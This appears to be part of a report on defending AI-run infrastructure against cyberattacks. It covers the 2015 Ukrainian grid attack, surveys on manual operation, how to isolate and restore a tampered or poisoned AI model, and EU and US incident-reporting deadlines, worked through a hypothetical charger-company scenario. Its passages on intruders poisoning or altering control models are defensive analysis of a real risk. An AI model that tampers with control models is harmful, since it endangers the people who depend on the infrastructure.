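Ukrainian electricity companies had to run their networks by hand after the cyberattack of 23 December 2015. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) and SANS (2016) describe in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* how the attackers opened circuit breakers at three companies, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. The attackers also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room.

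Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies had to operate with reduced automation long afterward. This recovery was possible because the breakers could still be operated by hand on site and the crews knew how to do it. An operator that removes hand controls because AI seems to make them redundant loses this way of restoring power.

The charger company never had the option of sending crews to every site. Visiting 400,000 homes for 15 minutes each would take 100,000 working hours, whereas one of the Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations, which crews can visit in an evening. The charger company therefore has to rely on the schedule stored in each charger.

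How many operators could manage without their control systems is less clear than a much-repeated figure suggests. A November 2026 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from the ninth annual State of ICS/OT Security Survey, which SANS (2026) presented on 10 November. SANS asked whether critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours:

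| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Other answers | 11% |

The largest group of respondents did not know whether their plant would have to stop, which is a serious finding but does not mean that 85% of plants would. The percentages also count people rather than plants, and no respondent had to prove their answer. Hinton adds that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

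The question describes a worse situation than losing an AI system. A waterworks that keeps its conventional controllers can switch off the AI and still run automatically. The 15% figure applies more directly to an attack that also disables those controllers, or to a plant that removed them when it installed the AI.

A 48-hour test of manual operation is shorter than many ransomware outages. In the SANS survey, 31% of ransomware incidents put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. An operator that can work by hand for only two days could run out of rested staff long before its systems return.

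Executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. Every security leader who answered expected production to continue after a complete compromise of the office network, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. Losing the office network is less serious than losing central control, so the results do not directly contradict each other. SANS also does not say how many leaders answered, and only 14% of them reported routine technical testing that could support their confidence.

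An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. That is far higher than 15%, but a plan that works in a short exercise may not work for two days. Staffing is one likely reason. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

### Responding to a suspected attack

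Staff first need to tell a fault from an attack. A fault often follows an update or affects one type of device. An attack is more likely if someone logged in at an odd hour, if equipment received commands that the AI never sent, or if only the readings that feed the AI disagree with independent instruments. These signs can mislead, as at the smaller Polish heating plant, where staff at first blamed a contractor. If staff can't explain the event within about five minutes, they should treat it as an attack, since the early steps are useful for a fault too.

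Next, staff isolate the AI system by closing its network connections and its supplier's remote access. They leave the computer switched on, because switching it off erases anything the intruder left in its working memory. They also disable the AI system's account so that nobody can use it from another machine. CISA recommends giving the AI a separate identity in the logs from people and other machines, which makes it much easier to tell which orders came from it.

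Isolation can itself cause harm if the equipment responds unsafely to a lost connection. The fictional chargers, as first designed, would all start when they lost contact. Staff should therefore have the fallback ready before they cut the connection, unless the AI is doing damage that must be stopped immediately. They should also check the fallback's settings against an offline copy, since an intruder may have changed them. At the water plant, the fallback might be a fixed dose per litre of flow, with a technician testing samples by hand every hour.

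While the fallback runs, someone not needed to operate the plant copies the evidence to storage that the affected network cannot reach. The evidence includes the model file, its settings, recent inputs and outputs, the commands sent, and the access records of the AI system and its suppliers.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. Six months is about 183 days, and Palo Alto Networks found an average of 185 days between an intruder's first activity and the effect on OT. An operator that keeps logs only for the legal minimum could therefore easily have deleted the record of how the intruder got in. Keeping access logs for two years would be more sensible, because storage costs little compared with an unexplained breach.

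Engineers need to restore a version of the model from before the intrusion, and even last week's backup may already contain the intruder's changes. They look for the earliest sign of the intruder, choose an older version, and compare its digital fingerprint with a record the intruder could not reach. They also reinstall the server's other software, replace every password and key it held, and leave out suspect data if they retrain the model. If no version is clearly clean, the plant stays on its fallback.

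Restoring an AI system can conflict with investigating the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that until the authorities have been informed, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Installing the clean model on a new machine and setting the old one aside avoids this problem. A small operator without a spare machine should at least keep a complete copy of the disk.

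Reconnecting the AI carries risk, so a manager who loses money every hour it is offline should not make the decision alone. Three conditions seem reasonable: engineers have found and closed the route the intruder used, readings from the independent instruments match those the AI receives, and the fallback still works. For the first week or so, the AI should only recommend actions, while staff compare its advice with the fallback. The charger company could then let it control 4,000 chargers and add more in stages.

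Sometimes nobody finds out how the intruder got in. Keeping the AI off permanently may then be too cautious, but the operator should reconnect it only behind limits that would hold if the same intruder returned, such as the 1,500 MW cap.

Recovery will probably take longer than planned. In the SANS survey, 27% of respondents expected to restore their most critical facility within a day. The share was 46% among those whose organisations tested their plans every year and included control systems in their continuity planning. But Hinton cites a finding by the data-security company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Hoffman reports in *Don't Just Detect, Restore* that almost 20% of industrial incidents in the previous year's SANS survey took more than a month to remediate.

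### One timeline for the charger company

Suppose an intruder starts the company's chargers on Monday 10 January 2028, after the high-risk rules for infrastructure have begun to apply. A large power cut follows, and the company realises at 18:20 that someone has hijacked its service. The company is both the provider and the operator of the AI system, and NIS2 covers it as an electricity company.

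NIS2 requires a company to report a significant incident in three stages, each with its own deadline. In the early warning, the company must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The fuller notification adds a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report explains the likely cause and what the company has done about it.

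Article 73 of the AI Act sets its own deadlines for reporting a "serious incident", and they depend on the harm. The Act's definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

| Deadline | Duty | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January, 18:20 (24 hours) | NIS2 early warning | The company to the national cyber incident response team or NIS2 authority |
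| 12 January (two days) | AI Act report on serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, unless the exception applies | The provider to the market surveillance authority |
| 13 January, 18:20 (72 hours) | NIS2 notification | As for the early warning |
| 13 January, 18:20 (72 hours) | Report under the US CIRCIA law, if its rule is in force and covers the company | A US company in the same position to CISA |
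| 20 January (ten days) | AI Act report if someone may have died, unless the exception applies | The provider to the market surveillance authority |
| 25 January (15 days) | AI Act report on other serious incidents, unless the exception applies | The provider to the market surveillance authority |
| 13 February (one month after the NIS2 notification) | NIS2 final report | As for the early warning |

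These dates are the latest allowed, and both laws call for earlier reports where possible. A provider that does not yet know the cause can send the authority an incomplete initial report and add details later, as the consultancy RSM notes.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so Teichmann is wrong to state that the Act creates no such notification duty. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the two-day rule for infrastructure. This mistake matters less for the charger company because of the exception in Article 73(9). If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

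The company is such a provider if NIS2 counts as equivalent, which the European Commission accepts in its 2025 draft guidance. It would then send the three NIS2 reports and probably nothing under Article 73, even if the power cut killed someone.

Reporting duties are less clear when the provider and operator are different companies. A water company that buys a dosing model reports to its NIS2 authority and must also tell the model's provider "immediately". According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours. The provider may be a software company that NIS2 does not cover. Article 73(9) is worded in terms of the provider's own duties, so this provider would have to report to the market surveillance authority within two days. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the draft's exception as applying to whole sectors, including critical infrastructure under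 NIS2, which would mean the provider does not have to report.

The narrower reading of the exception fits the text of the law better. It is also safer to follow, because a missing report could leave the provider's other customers running the same compromised model, whereas an unnecessary one takes the provider a few hours of work.

### The United States is still waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require covered organisations to report qualifying incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Neither duty applied in early December 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. As far as public reports show,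 the government had not published it since. CISA had already missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule.

According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, companies in the bulk electricity system already report incidents to CISA and E-ISAC under a standard called CIP-008-6. Mascellino's claim that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA is therefore slightly too broad. The Department of Energy separately collects reports on Form OE-417.

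The electricity standard has produced little information. Companies filed sixteen reports in its first four years, and none described an incident that met its definition of a reportable cyber security incident. A US company that schedules home chargers probably falls outside the standard because its equipment is in people's garages rather than on the bulk system. It could lose control of 2,400 MW and have no federal duty to report the attack, unless another rule covers it, such as the four-day disclosure rule for publicly traded companies.

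Some American utilities must send several reports about one incident. The Government Accountability Office counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Staff who are running a plant by hand should not have to work out which rules apply. A utility should therefore list the recipients and deadlines in advance and assign the reporting to someone outside the control room.

### What falls between the regimes

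Information about the AI can get lost even when everyone follows the reporting rules. The charger company's NIS2 reports go to a cybersecurity authority, which may have no particular reason to ask about the model's version or training data. If the intruder poisoned a component that other companies also use, the authority responsible for AI might never hear of it. The revised American form has a similar weakness. According to Mascellino, it covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, but a poisoned model does not clearly belong in any of these categories.

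The word "irreversible" leaves another gap. If engineers restore power within an hour, the disruption was serious but arguably not irreversible, so the two-day rule may not apply. The report might then be due within ten or 15 days if someone was hurt or property was badly damaged, and otherwise might not be required. DLA Piper notes that businesses have criticised the definition for its vague terms.

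Near misses mostly fall outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because a serious incident has to lead to harm. Suppose the water company finds during a routine test that someone has altered its dosing model, and replaces it before anyone receives a wrong dose. NIS2 may still require a report, since it also covers events capable of causing severe disruption. But a small company outside NIS2 may have no duty to report the discovery, even though doing so could protect the provider's other customers. There may also be no duty to report a compromised forecast if it is not legally high-risk and its user is too small for NIS2.

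All these deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. An operator may go months without reporting an attack if it mistakes the attack for an ordinary fault, as the Polish heating plant did, and never compares its logs.

Operators can close part of the gap by contract. The water company can require its provider to warn every customer within 24 hours of learning that someone has tampered with a model, and can promise to report its own findings just as quickly. It can also report near misses voluntarily, provided it removes plant diagrams and other details that would help future attackers.
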